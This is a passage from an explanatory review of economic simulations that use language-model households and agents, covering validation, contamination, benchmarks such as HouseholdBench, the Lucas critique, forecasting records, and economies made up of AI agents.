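A random control takes the least computing, since agents that act at random make no calls to a language model. Itkin recommends running it first and discarding any pattern that the random agents reproduce. *SimCity* compares its city with other simulators but does not test random or rule-based agents inside the city. Doing so would show how much of Engel's law comes from the minimum purchases. A simple formula fitted to the model's own answers is a more demanding control. If it reproduces the pattern, the researcher can see from the formula which response matters, as Itkin did.

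Researchers can test for recall by disguising the economy. They could call wages "tokens", call goods "blue units" and remove words such as "inflation", while keeping every number and formula. If the pattern disappears, the model was probably responding to the labels. They could also reverse a rule, so that prices rise when there is a surplus, and see whether the agents adapt to the new rule or act as if the textbook one still applied. Larooij and Törnberg describe a test of this kind, in which the builders of a simulation of wars between countries inserted false facts and revealed the countries' real names to see how the outcome changed.

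Neither EconAgent nor *SimCity* has had such a test. The closest is Li and colleagues' run without the perception module, in which unemployment and inflation became "too stable". The team attributes this to households no longer noticing changes in their circumstances. But the run removed the households' profiles along with the economic vocabulary, so it can't show whether the vocabulary was responsible.

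Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can also affect a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They wrote the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. With GPT-5.2, the format alone changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while with another model the rate barely changed. Ye and colleagues argue that a simulation can look realistic and still give very different results after trivial changes, so a claim about policy needs more checks than a claim that a pattern is worth studying. They count simulations like EconAgent among those that need such checks.

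Researchers can also build and adjust the simulation using one set of patterns, then write down what it should show for another set before checking the results. Predicting the size of a relationship is a better test than predicting its sign, because a curve has a 50 percent chance of sloping the right way by accident. EconAgent, for example, reproduces Okun's law with the right sign but half the right size. The predictions also need an independent date stamp. Itkin recorded predictions for several experiments in advance but admits that the project's files stored them together with the results, so the files can't prove which came first.

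Few language-model simulations of any kind have been validated to a high standard. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on interacting language-model agents, found through a March 2025 search. For 14 of them, the main evidence was a resemblance to well-known social patterns, the approach they consider most exposed to contamination. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to a person or to another language model. Roughly half did include an objective comparison with outside data. One researcher classified all the papers, so a second reader might change some of the counts.

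Larooij and Törnberg suggest that, at a minimum, results should hold over several runs, the evidence should come from real human data, and the test should concern what the simulation is meant to explain. *SimCity* meets the first requirement. But a simulation built to compare income taxes should match how people's work and earnings respond to tax, and none of the seven patterns on the checklist measures that.

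## Do language-model households behave like real ones?

A more direct test is to compare simulated households with records of what real households said and did. Researchers had an argument for expecting the two to match before they had much evidence that they did. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first circulated in 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue that language models are "implicit computational models of humans". They call such a model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They suggest using it in the same way, by giving it money, information and preferences, putting it in a situation, and seeing what it does.

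Horton and colleagues argue that developers train chatbots to respond roughly as a person would, on text that includes everyday talk about money and work and most published social science. They acknowledge that the published research also brings a risk of contamination.

Horton and colleagues support the argument with five simulated experiments. One is based on a 1986 survey in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked whether a hardware store could fairly raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of people called it unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question 100 times for each combination of six political outlooks and four new prices. Left-wing personas always judged the $20 price unfair, conservatives and libertarians objected less, and bigger rises generally got worse ratings. These effects persisted when the question was translated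 into ten languages or the shovels were replaced with other goods, such as a bakery's bread before a holiday. In another experiment, a simulated employer facing a higher minimum wage hired dishwashers with more experience, as a field experiment with real employers would suggest.

These results get the direction right, but it is harder to judge whether they get the size right. Kahneman's team reported little about its respondents, so nobody knows which mix of political personas to compare with the 82 percent. In about half of the combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times, and real socialists do not agree with each other that often. Horton and colleagues consider such simulations closer to economic theory than to data collection, and say researchers still have to confirm the results with people. (Horton advises Anthropic, and all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot,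 whose software runs such simulations.) A simulated economy also has to get the size of responses right, because its totals depend on how much each household spends and works.

### A benchmark built from household surveys

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests the size as well as the direction of models' predictions. It turns six American surveys, with 21.7 million observations, into 32 prediction tasks about spending, income, work, housing and beliefs about the economy. In 18 of the tasks, a model predicts a household's answer from its background, its past and the state of the economy. The other 14, called policy-response tasks, add an outside change, such as a tax rebate, a lost job or a hypothetical rise in income.

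In one example, the prompt describes a divorced 66-year-old woman in the rural Midwest who spent $3,896, $5,464 and $4,994 in three successive quarters. She received $600 in 2008 stimulus payments in the last of those quarters and another $600 in the next. The model has to predict her spending in that next quarter, which was $3,802.

For tasks with numerical answers, the benchmark measures

relative error = sum of the model's errors / sum of the errors of a no-change guess

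where every error counts as positive. The no-change guess is that households will do what they did last time or, if the question is about a hypothetical change, that they will not respond. For this woman the guess is $4,994, which is $1,192 too high. A model that predicted $4,400 would be $598 too high, for a relative error of 0.50. A score below 1 beats the no-change guess.

The team also trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, separately for each task on up to 400,000 past examples. The 13 language models got no training examples. For tasks that involve predicting a category, such as employed, unemployed or out of the labour force, the score weights rare and common outcomes equally.

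| Predictor | Relative error on numbers (lower is better) | Score on categories (higher is better) | Average rank, 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.811 | 0.432 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.413 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 | 0.399 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.406 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.385 | 8.4 |
| No-change guess | 1.000 | 0.315 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 0.346 | 13.5 |

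The tree model came first, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was close enough that the margins of error on their ranks overlap. This is a good result for Fable 5.1, which had no training on the tasks. The results of the lowest-ranked models are more relevant to the simulated economies published so far, most of which ran on models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. HouseholdBench did not test these, but they are older and weaker than the leaders, so their households were probably less accurate too.

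On the numerical policy-response tasks, Fable 5.1 cut the error by 13.6 percent compared with assuming no change, Opus 5 by 9.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.7 percent. XGBoost cut it by about 21 percent, but it needed training on records of how households behaved around the same policy or shock. The best argument for using a language model is that no such records exist for a new policy.

A model can have a lower error without predicting the response to the policy correctly. For the Midwestern woman, guessing the average of her three earlier quarters, $4,785, gives a relative error of 0.82 without using the stimulus payment. Spending varies from quarter to quarter, so a guess near a household's usual level will often be more accurate than repeating the last figure. HouseholdBench does not include this average among its baselines. A stricter test would ask each model for one prediction with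 the payment and one without it, then compare the difference with the best estimate of the payment's effect on real households.

No model beat the no-change guess on tasks that ask for people's own probabilities, such as their chance of losing a job. In the tasks without a policy change, 27 percent of these answers exactly repeated the person's previous answer, and the models predicted a change too often.

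### What would the errors do to an economy?

Random errors partly cancel out when a program adds up thousands of households. Huang and colleagues also found errors that mostly go in the same direction, which do not cancel out. In one task, models predicted what share of a 10 percent rise in income a household would spend or donate. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40 percent, while the median household said 5 percent.

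The simplest multiplier in economics shows why this matters. One household's spending is another's income, so if everyone spends a share c of any extra income, an extra dollar of government purchases raises total spending by

1 + c + c² + … = 1 / (1 − c)

With c at 0.05 the total is $1.05, and with c at 0.35 it is about $1.54. The gap is much wider for cash payments, because only the share that households spend enters the economy, which makes the total c / (1 − c). A $1 billion payment would add $53 million of spending with c at 0.05 and $538 million with c at 0.35, so a planner who relied on the simulated households would expect about ten times as much added spending.

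That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because totals depend on the mean, which can be far from the median. If six households in ten would spend 5 percent of the extra income and the other four would spend 60 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 27. The models probably overshoot the mean too, since the benchmark's average signed errors show them predicting stronger responses than households report on these tasks. But the overshoot could be much smaller than a comparison of 5 with 35 suggests.

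The wording of the question also differs slightly from the paper's description. Huang and colleagues describe the rise in income as permanent, but the prompt says only that income "changes unexpectedly next year". In theory, people spend less of a rise they expect to be temporary, so omitting "permanent" should have lowered the models' answers and does not explain why they were high.

The models may also be closer than the survey to what people actually do. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles, whose 2006 study inspired one of the benchmark's tasks, found that households spent 20 to 40 percent of the 2001 tax rebates on nondurable goods within about three months. A one-off rebate differs from a rise in income, but people may well spend more than they say they would. The models' figure of 30 to 40 percent may also come from studies like this one.

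The second large error is about finding work. Of the unemployed people in one task, half were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of them. If the same share leaves unemployment every month, the average spell lasts 1 divided by that share, or 2 months at 50 percent and about 17 months at 6 percent. Now suppose that 2 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and that everyone who leaves unemployment finds work. The unemployment rate settles at

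job losses / (job losses + exits)

which is 0.02 / 0.52, or 4 percent, with the real exit rate, and 0.02 / 0.08, or 25 percent, with the simulated one. (Real spells average more than two months, because people who have been out of work for a long time find jobs more slowly.)

However, the models had to give a single best guess, which can make a slight majority look unanimous. Even a model that understood the labour market well could therefore predict close to 100 percent. The same thing may have happened in the simulation of 12 million, where the older households all put off a purchase. This error would matter less in simulations that, like EconAgent, ask for a probability and make a random draw.

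Best guesses also miss rare events. None of the three models identified any of the unemployed people who stopped looking for work, and GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every household in five of the nine category tasks. A simulation that used its answers directly could easily have no early retirements or no house moves.

### Did the models already know the answers?

Most of the survey data was public before companies trained these models, so contamination could have improved the scores. Huang and colleagues held back everything released after 16 February 2026. They also separately examined 454 records released from July 2026, after Fable 5.1's June training-data cutoff. Accuracy did not fall systematically on either set. They suggest that training text rarely includes an individual household's answers.

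This eases the worry about memorised survey answers, though a sample of 454 records over nine tasks would reveal only a large drop. It can't rule out contamination in tasks about past policies, because the 2001 rebates and the 2008 payments predate the models' cutoffs and economists have been publishing estimates of their effects for years.

National figures are more likely to leak into a model's training data than one household's answers, because news reports repeat them. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) asked a range of OpenAI models how fast British prices were rising, without giving them price data. The answers rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release, even among models with the same stated training cutoff. The later models had probably been trained on text about the 2022 inflation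 surge. If so, simulated households in a 2019 economy could worry about a price shock that had not yet happened.

### How much survey data is a model worth?

A score such as 0.878 gives little idea of how much a language model knows about households. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, express that knowledge as a number of people. First they measure the language model's prediction error, e(LLM). Then they train an ordinary statistical program on larger and larger samples of real people and record its error e(N) at each sample size N. The equivalent sample size is

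N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM)

If N* is 500, the model's built-in knowledge is worth a survey of 500 people for that question.

GPT-4 was tested on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, one of the surveys in HouseholdBench. The data came out in October 2024, well after the model's April 2023 training cutoff. Each prompt described a person's age, job, education, family, health and religion, and asked for one missing fact. At 95 percent confidence, GPT-4 predicted home ownership at least as well as a statistical program trained on data from 590 to 676 people, depending on the program. The equivalent figure was 41 to 59 people for drinking and 17 to 20 for hourly wages.

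For smoking, the figure was one. A program with data on only one person can do little more than guess that everyone else is like that person, and Gao and colleagues could not show that GPT-4 did better. All these figures are lower bounds, and newer models may score higher. But someone building a simulation can't assume that a model that does well on housing will also do well on pay. All four questions are about what people are like, but Gao and colleagues set out a way to apply the measure to the effect of a treatment, such as giving people health insurance, which would be closer to what a policy simulation needs.

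### What do simulated households expect?

Households decide how much to save and what pay to ask for partly based on the prices they expect, so a simulation also needs realistic expectations. Anesti and colleagues tested the expectations of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model they chose because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. They gave it the personas of 4,472 people who answered the Bank of England's survey in February 2023. The prompt also included recent price rises, such as 17 percent for food and 88 percent for energy.

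The researchers set the model's temperature using the November 2022 survey. At the highest setting they tried, 1.5, the model's average answer for inflation over the past year was 9.1 percent, compared with about 8.7 percent among real respondents and an official figure of 9.3 percent. The model also reproduced some known differences between groups, such as those by income and housing tenure.

The match for individuals was much worse, with a correlation of about 0.05 between the model's answer for a person and that person's own answer. The personas contained little detail, which may explain part of this. The average also matched partly because of mistakes. At temperature 0 it was too high, at 10.8 percent. Raising the temperature lowered it, partly because more personas answered that prices were falling even though their prompts described rising prices.

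GPT-3.5 did worse at matching people's expectations of future inflation. Real respondents expected inflation to fall back towards its usual range within a few years, but the model's answers for two to five years ahead stayed high. Simulated households with such expectations might rush to spend before prices rose further, and a central bank that real households trusted would appear to have lost their trust.

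Simulated households answer more like real ones when they are given more information about each person. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave theirs survey respondents' characteristics and earlier expectations, along with posts from the social network X, then reran survey experiments on inflation, unemployment and house prices. The answers were closer to people's than those from plain prompts, but still varied less than real people's. When the team removed one component at a time, they found that the earlier expectations mattered most for matching the spread of answers.

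The improvement therefore comes largely from telling the model what real people had already said, which fits the large share of unchanged answers in HouseholdBench. This improvement is hard to carry over to a long simulation, because a researcher can supply real earlier expectations for the first month, but after that the households have only their own simulated ones.

Newer models will not necessarily fix this. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with a large set of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Answers to questions about preferences became more human as the models became larger or more advanced, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Simulated households built on them might therefore have human-like preferences but make more rational forecasts than people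 do, and would probably see through a temporary tax cut more readily than real households.

### Can training close the gap?

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model in their table, on about 100,000 examples from the 18 tasks without policy changes, then had it answer each question 16 times and averaged the answers. Its relative error on the numerical tasks it had trained on fell from 1.14 to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1's 0.89. A model this small is also cheap enough to run for large populations.

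On the policy-response tasks, which the team left out of the training, the error fell from 1.43 to 1.13. The drop supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the gains carry over to new policies, but an error of 1.13 is still worse than assuming that households do not respond at all. Training alone raised the error of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1.04 to 1.18 on the same tasks, and averaging 16 answers only brought it back to 1.03.

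Averaging gives the most accurate prediction for each household because the random part of each answer cancels out, but it also makes the simulated population less varied, which the benchmark's error measure doesn't capture. If a family has a one in ten chance of buying a $30,000 car this year, the average of many simulated answers will be around $3,000, although the family will spend either $30,000 or nothing.

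### Why too little variety changes the totals

Suppose 100 workers each have a lowest wage they will accept, spread evenly between $10 and $30 an hour. If the wage falls from $21 to $19, about ten of them quit. If a simulation gives every worker the average minimum of $20, all 100 quit, even though the average is correct. The simulation errs in the opposite direction if the wage falls from $25 to $21, because 20 real workers would quit and no simulated ones would.

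Differences between households also affect how much of a government payment gets spent. Suppose half of households spend 90 percent of any extra money and the other half spend 10 percent. A simulation in which every household spends 50 percent gives the right total if everyone receives the same payment. If only the first half receives it, the simulation predicts that they will spend 50 percent, when real households would spend 90 percent.

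Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested whether decision models, a new type of AI model, reproduce the variety in people's answers better than language models do. A decision model reads a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The team compared ten decision models with eight language models, using personas of 1,000 households from a New York Fed survey. The survey asks what people would do with 10 percent more or less income, and offers seven answers, such as "Spend some and save some".

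Each model's score measures how far its distribution of answers was from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving all seven answers equal probability scored 0.66. Most language models did worse than this uninformed guess, scoring between 1.22 and 2.47, because they kept giving the same few answers. Among the language models, only GLM Flash and Gemini Argon beat it. The four leading decision models did better than every language model, with scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

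The team found a similar difference using a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between an ordinary office job and an alternative, such as one with the option to work from home. As the wage gap between the two jobs changed, real applicants shifted gradually from one to the other, and so did the leading decision models. The language models switched almost all at once, like the 100 identical workers above. Neither type of model was as inattentive as people. The original study estimated that 25 to 30 percent of applicants were not paying attention, and Saxena and colleagues removed their effect from the human results before comparing. A simulated workforce with no inattentive people would react more sharply to pay and taxes than a real one.

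The evidence from economic games is weaker. The four leading decision models came closer than the language models to the spread of people's choices about sharing money and taking risks. But even the best beat a uniform guess by only 2.4 percent of the range of possible answers, and one of the four, Jev, did worse than the guess. Language models were better at giving the typical answer, but several gave typical answers more often than people do, another sign of too little variety.

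Decision models are also cheap. The team estimates that simulating 10,000 agents over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with a leading decision model, compared with $400 to $600 with GPT-6 Sol or Gemini Argon. However, decision models need a list of options. Companies also trained them after the survey and the experiments were published, so contamination is possible here too.

The spending test also pools all 1,000 answers, so a model could produce the right number of savers but make the wrong households save. That might not matter for a payment to everyone, but a planner choosing between helping poor families and middle-income ones needs to know which households would spend the money.

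## Can a simulated reform predict a real one?

Suppose a finance ministry is considering raising the top income tax rate, on income above $400,000, from 40 to 50 percent, and the change improves welfare in a simulated economy. The ministry can rely on this result only if simulated taxpayers respond to the tax as real ones would, simulated markets pass on those responses as real markets do, the simulated population resembles the country's, and voters accept the measure of welfare.

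### From a simulated result to advice

How taxpayers respond determines whether the reform raises any money. Someone who earns $1.2 million, the average for the richest 1 percent of Americans in 2007, pays $320,000 on income above the threshold at a 40 percent rate. A 50 percent rate would bring in another $80,000 if reported income stayed the same. With an elasticity of taxable income of 0.25, reported income falls by about 4.5 percent and the gain shrinks to $53,000. With an elasticity of 0.57 the gain is $21,000, and with an elasticity of 1 the government loses $20,000.

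In the LLM Economist, income is a fixed skill multiplied by hours, so top earners can respond to a tax change only by working more or less. Real top earners can also take a bonus early, be paid in shares or move abroad. Karten and colleagues list the fixed skills among their simulation's limitations. In reality, a higher top rate might put some people off training for highly paid work, and that effect would take years to appear.

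Markets then spread the response to other people. For example, a company founder who works less may hire fewer staff. The LLM Economist has no firms or trade, so one worker's hours affect the others only through the shared tax revenue. The AI Economist has trade but only a handful of workers, so it probably exaggerates how much each worker affects the others.

The starting population can also be unrepresentative. If a program draws 100 workers at random, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none of them belongs to the richest 1 percent. In that case, raising a tax rate that only the richest 1 percent pay changes nothing in the simulation. Karten and colleagues also drew their workers' traits from separate census totals, so links between traits such as age and occupation are only approximate.

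Under the LLM Economist's welfare measure, a unit of utility counts 60 times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $1.2 million, a weighting that not every voter would accept. This weighting should favour high taxes at the top, yet in the economy with seven brackets the planner lowered the top rate by 5 percentage points. Karten and colleagues attribute the cut to the different weights on different people. A more likely cause is the penalty for dissatisfied personas, some of whom resent high taxes. A minister told only that the simulation favours a lower top rate would not know that the result might depend on how a language model portrays an angry entrepreneur.

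### Do adapting agents escape the Lucas critique?

A simulation could pass all of these checks under today's taxes and still fail under new ones, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Zheng and colleagues write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since its workers adapt to each policy.

The paper's own results are a good argument for simulating reforms. The trained workers did not shift income between years under the US-style tax, so an economist who had studied them only under that tax would have predicted no shifting under any other. Shifting appeared in the simulation under another schedule because the workers had to solve a new problem under each one.

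The simulated workers' goals stay the same whatever the tax, but real people's goals may change. If a high top rate lasted for 20 years, executives might come to see a smaller salary as normal, and a forecast that assumed their old ambitions would fail much as the equations Lucas criticized did. Economists who build equilibrium models also assume fixed preferences, but they try to estimate them from data. No data exist on how much people dislike a simulated task such as gathering wood.

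Language-model agents are trained on text that people wrote under past policies, including many accounts of how taxpayers reacted to earlier reforms. A simulated household may therefore reproduce past patterns of behavior that a new policy could change, the problem Lucas warned about. But the text covers many countries and kinds of policy, and it includes people's reasons as well as their actions. A researcher can also write in the prompt that a tax change will last only a year, which an equation fitted to past averages cannot use.

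Lucas's investment tax credit example would make a good test. A researcher could offer simulated firms a permanent credit and then one that ends next year, and check whether the temporary credit produces a much larger increase in investment. The researcher would need to disguise the example, because Lucas's work is probably in the models' training data.

Karten and colleagues argue instead that voting "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rules can change along with the economy. This has some merit, since Lucas's firms cared about how often the credit came and went, and elections give a simulated policy a realistic way to change. But the LLM Economist's workers can't save, invest or train, and their utility at each step depends only on that step's income, taxes and hours. A worker who expects a tax cut after the next election therefore has no reason to act differently now. Voting makes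 the policy change more often without adding the forward-looking behaviour that the critique is about.

The problem persists in more advanced simulators. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a blueprint for "economic world models" and sort existing ones into six levels, from economies with fixed rules to ones that correct themselves against new real-world data. They warn that even a high-ranking system can give inconsistent answers about a policy change if its learned parts do not reflect the data that the changed economy would produce. A language model's training text comes from the world without the reform, so a simulated household can change its answers in response to a new tax, but those answers still draw on experience of an economy without it.

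### Why past reforms are a weak test

Researchers can test a simulation on a past reform by comparing its result with what people did, as one team did with China's 2018 tax cut. But if simulated households spent as much of the 2001 American tax rebates as real ones did, the match would not show whether the model had predicted their spending or reproduced a published estimate from its training data. Removing the names and dates helps only a little, since a one-off payment during a particular recession is easy to recognise.

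A reform that takes effect after the model's training cutoff is a better test, but the model's training data may still include forecasts that governments and research institutes published while the reform was under debate. The simulation therefore has to be more accurate than those forecasts and than a guess that nothing will change. Researchers also need a good estimate of the reform's actual effect, which usually means comparing taxpayers it affected with similar ones it did not. They need more than one reform, because a simulation with no predictive ability would get the direction of a single effect right half the time.

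There appears to be no published test of this kind for a whole economy of language-model agents, although one could easily be missed in a fast-growing literature. HouseholdBench includes records from after one model's cutoff, but it tests separate households. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System* (2026) compares an economy of 100 agents with real swings in output and prices, but the comparison doesn't include a policy change. On its measure of how well a simulation catches turning points, simple language-model agents scored 60 percent for yearly data and 36 percent for daily data.

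### The closest thing to a whole-economy test

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) simulated the US economy without using a language model for the households. They trained a program on the Consumer Expenditure Survey from 2014 to 2018 to predict how each household's spending and hours of work would change. They then placed the simulated households in a structured model of the economy, tuned the model to match national figures for 2015 to 2019, and tested it on later years.

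As a group, the simulated households resembled the real ones. The simulated and real distributions overlapped by 94.9 percent for spending and 78 percent for working hours. Individual changes were much harder to predict. Guessing the average change for everyone would give an error of 1, and the simulation's errors were 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours. The simulation also produced too few people without work. Among real respondents, 24 percent reported zero hours, while only 7 percent of simulated ones would have had none.

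Starting from the actual figures for 2023, the model forecast output, consumption and the stock of capital in 2024 to within 0.8 percent. But American output grew by nearly 3 percent in both years, so repeating the previous year's growth would also have predicted output well within that margin. In a longer run that started in 2014, the model missed the slump of 2020, though it could not fairly be expected to predict a pandemic. Its errors for yearly growth in output and consumption were also slightly larger than those of an older equilibrium-style model that Mi and colleagues used as a benchmark.

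The simulation represented the pandemic by cutting working hours in 2020 to 92 percent of what households had planned. Output fell by 3.3 percent, then rose by 5.2 percent when the restriction ended, close to the real rebound of 6.1 percent. Consumption rose by only 3.1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent in reality. The size of the cut was hypothetical, so the rebound is better evidence than the fall.

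For a finance ministry, the most useful result is that two models disagreed about how the same policy would affect output. Mi and colleagues ran their own model and the benchmark through the same years of American history, then used each to simulate a government that borrowed heavily in the early years while adjusting taxes to match. Consumption rose and investment fell in both models, but output rose by 0.1 percent in theirs and fell by 0.5 percent in the benchmark, mainly because the benchmark's firms ended up with less capital. Mi and colleagues point out that no real data exist for a policy that never happened, so the comparison cannot show which model is right.

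Mi and colleagues also let a DeepSeek language model try out tax policies in the simulator before choosing one. Compared with the same model deciding without the simulator, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and by 2025 simulated output was 8.9 percent higher. Total hours worked were 13 percent higher, or more than five extra hours on a 40-hour week, which is a very large response to a tax change. The simulator was used both to choose the policy and to score it, so a policy that exploited an error in how the simulated households react to tax would still score well. The households' decision rules were learned under the taxes of 2014 to 2018 and stayed fixed when taxes changed, which exposes the result to the Lucas critique.

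### How well have older models forecast?

Simulations with hand-written rules have a longer record. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, credits Barbara Bergmann with the first one built on national data, a 1974 model that matched American statistics for 1967 to 1970. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), the most influential recent example, simulates Austria at full scale, with 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million others and firms in 62 industries.

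Researchers set an agent-based model to match the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and ran it forward for up to three years, averaging 500 runs each time. They compared its forecasts with those of a vector autoregression, a purely statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The agent-based model's forecasts of economic output had smaller errors, especially further ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. Performing about as well as a standard forecasting tool was still an achievement, since agent-based models had mostly been used to reproduce stylised facts.

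A model can forecast national output well even if its simulated people respond incorrectly to policy. For 2010, Poledna and colleagues set each household's consumption at about 94 percent of its income. Under such a rule, households would spend nearly all of a one-off tax rebate, far more than Americans spent of their rebates in 2001. To keep the model simple, the team also left out the rising rates of the Austrian tax code and taxed every household's income at the same average rate, 21 percent that year. Researchers therefore could not use this version to study a higher top rate.

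Much simpler models can forecast about as well. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses about 2,000 simulated workers who follow a few fixed rules. Its main input is one table per year showing what each industry buys from the others. Over nine Austrian forecasts, the average error for growth was 1.22 percentage points, close to the 1.3 that Jaraiz cites for the International Monetary Fund in rich countries. In five years without a crisis, the error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the best Austrian institute, though any forecaster looks better when the bad years are left out. The same model overestimated growth by 3.7 points a year in Germany and 2.8 in France.

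Jaraiz concludes that the table of industries holds much of the information needed for a forecast. If so, forecasting accuracy is a weak measure of the agents' quality, and replacing simple rules with a language model might improve the forecasts very little. Some parts of the economy also remain hard to forecast. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which extends the approach to 38 countries, none of the models compared predicted Austrian investment well.

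### What do central banks use?

Central banks use agent-based models. In *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a Bank of England working paper, Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025) found that policy institutions had used them increasingly over the previous decade. In the version published in 2026, they describe the models as "effective complementary tools" with substantial room for improvement. Poledna and colleagues used their model of Austria to estimate the effects of the country's pandemic lockdowns, and got results close to those of its main forecasting institutions. Jaraiz names models at the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy that build on the Austrian one.

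It is hard to find a central bank that has based a decision on a simulated economy of language-model agents. The Bank of England paper that tested GPT-3.5's inflation expectations examined whether such agents are realistic, and did not use them to set interest rates. It is unclear whether any finance ministry uses them, since ministries do not publish all their internal analysis.

### Exploring theory and forecasting people

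A simulation can teach economists something without predicting what a real country will do. For example, the elasticity puzzle in The AI Economist pointed to an effect that the Saez formula leaves out, which is that others lose trade when a big customer works less. Economists can now look for that effect in equations and in real data, whether or not the four simulated builders resemble real people.

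Trained agents and written rules are better than language models for building a theory, because a theorist has to state the theory's assumptions and nobody can list a language model's. Language-model households are more useful as a source of ideas, such as a kind of caution that a standard model leaves out. A researcher can then write the idea as a formula and test it.

The evidence so far does not support using language models to forecast how people will respond to a reform. The best models predict individual households' responses only modestly better than a guess of no change, and no whole-economy test has isolated the effect of a reform. A ministry with no data on a new policy could reasonably use simulated households to list possible reactions and then ask real people about them, but it should not use the simulation for the revenue estimate in its budget.

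### Economies whose members are AI agents

The objections change when the agents in a simulation stand for AI agents, because the model itself is then under study. It no longer has to behave like a person. Contamination no longer matters either, since a trading agent trained on economics textbooks will use that knowledge in a real market too.

Such economies are beginning to exist. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents bid to work on a problem and gain or lose virtual money based on their contributions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect much larger ones, in which personal assistants negotiate and pay each other on behalf of their users. They ask whether people will design these economies deliberately or let them emerge by accident, and how "permeable" they will be, meaning how easily events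 inside them can affect the human economy.

Tomašev and colleagues draw their main warning from the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. In a permeable economy of AI agents, a similar crash could cost people real money before anyone could step in. A separate currency for agents might limit the damage, but sealing their economy off completely would make it useless. The researchers also worry about inequality, because early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and small advantages could add up if assistants bargain thousands of times a day.

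Han and colleagues propose using simulated economies to look for such problems, including collusion and chains of failures, before companies release agents. That work is at an early stage. They used language models to screen 7,836 papers, with people checking the doubtful cases, and classified 737 as simulations of the relevant kind. Most were in the three lowest levels of the classification, which cover fixed rules, adaptive rules, and language-model agents in an economy whose rules do not change. Almost none kept correcting themselves against real data.

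Regmi and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments so far. A hundred language-model agents work, shop and run businesses in a simulated copy of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Each agent has a cash wallet and a bank balance, and can choose from 19 actions. The team analysed 91 runs containing 2.44 million decisions.

In one experiment they varied the number of tourists. The averages below are for runs of two simulated weeks.

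| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue more than quadrupled, while wages rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. Wages therefore fell from 90 percent of revenue to 20 percent. Prices hardly moved either, with about 0.3 percent of menu items changing price at every level of tourism. Business owners could change prices, but they did so only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions.

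In another experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, more than the other agents spent in a month at their usual rate. Nearly 13 days later, they still had 96.7 percent of it. Two estimates of their marginal propensity to consume were 3.3 and 4.0 percent, neither distinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues cite 20 to 50 percent for people, though the comparison is a little unfair because studies of people often cover several months. The agents may also have had little to buy, since food is the only purchase the team lists among their economic actions.

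The agents' wealth rankings changed more in longer simulations. After two weeks, they were almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as most do, would conclude that the rich stay rich and miss the slow change in the rankings.

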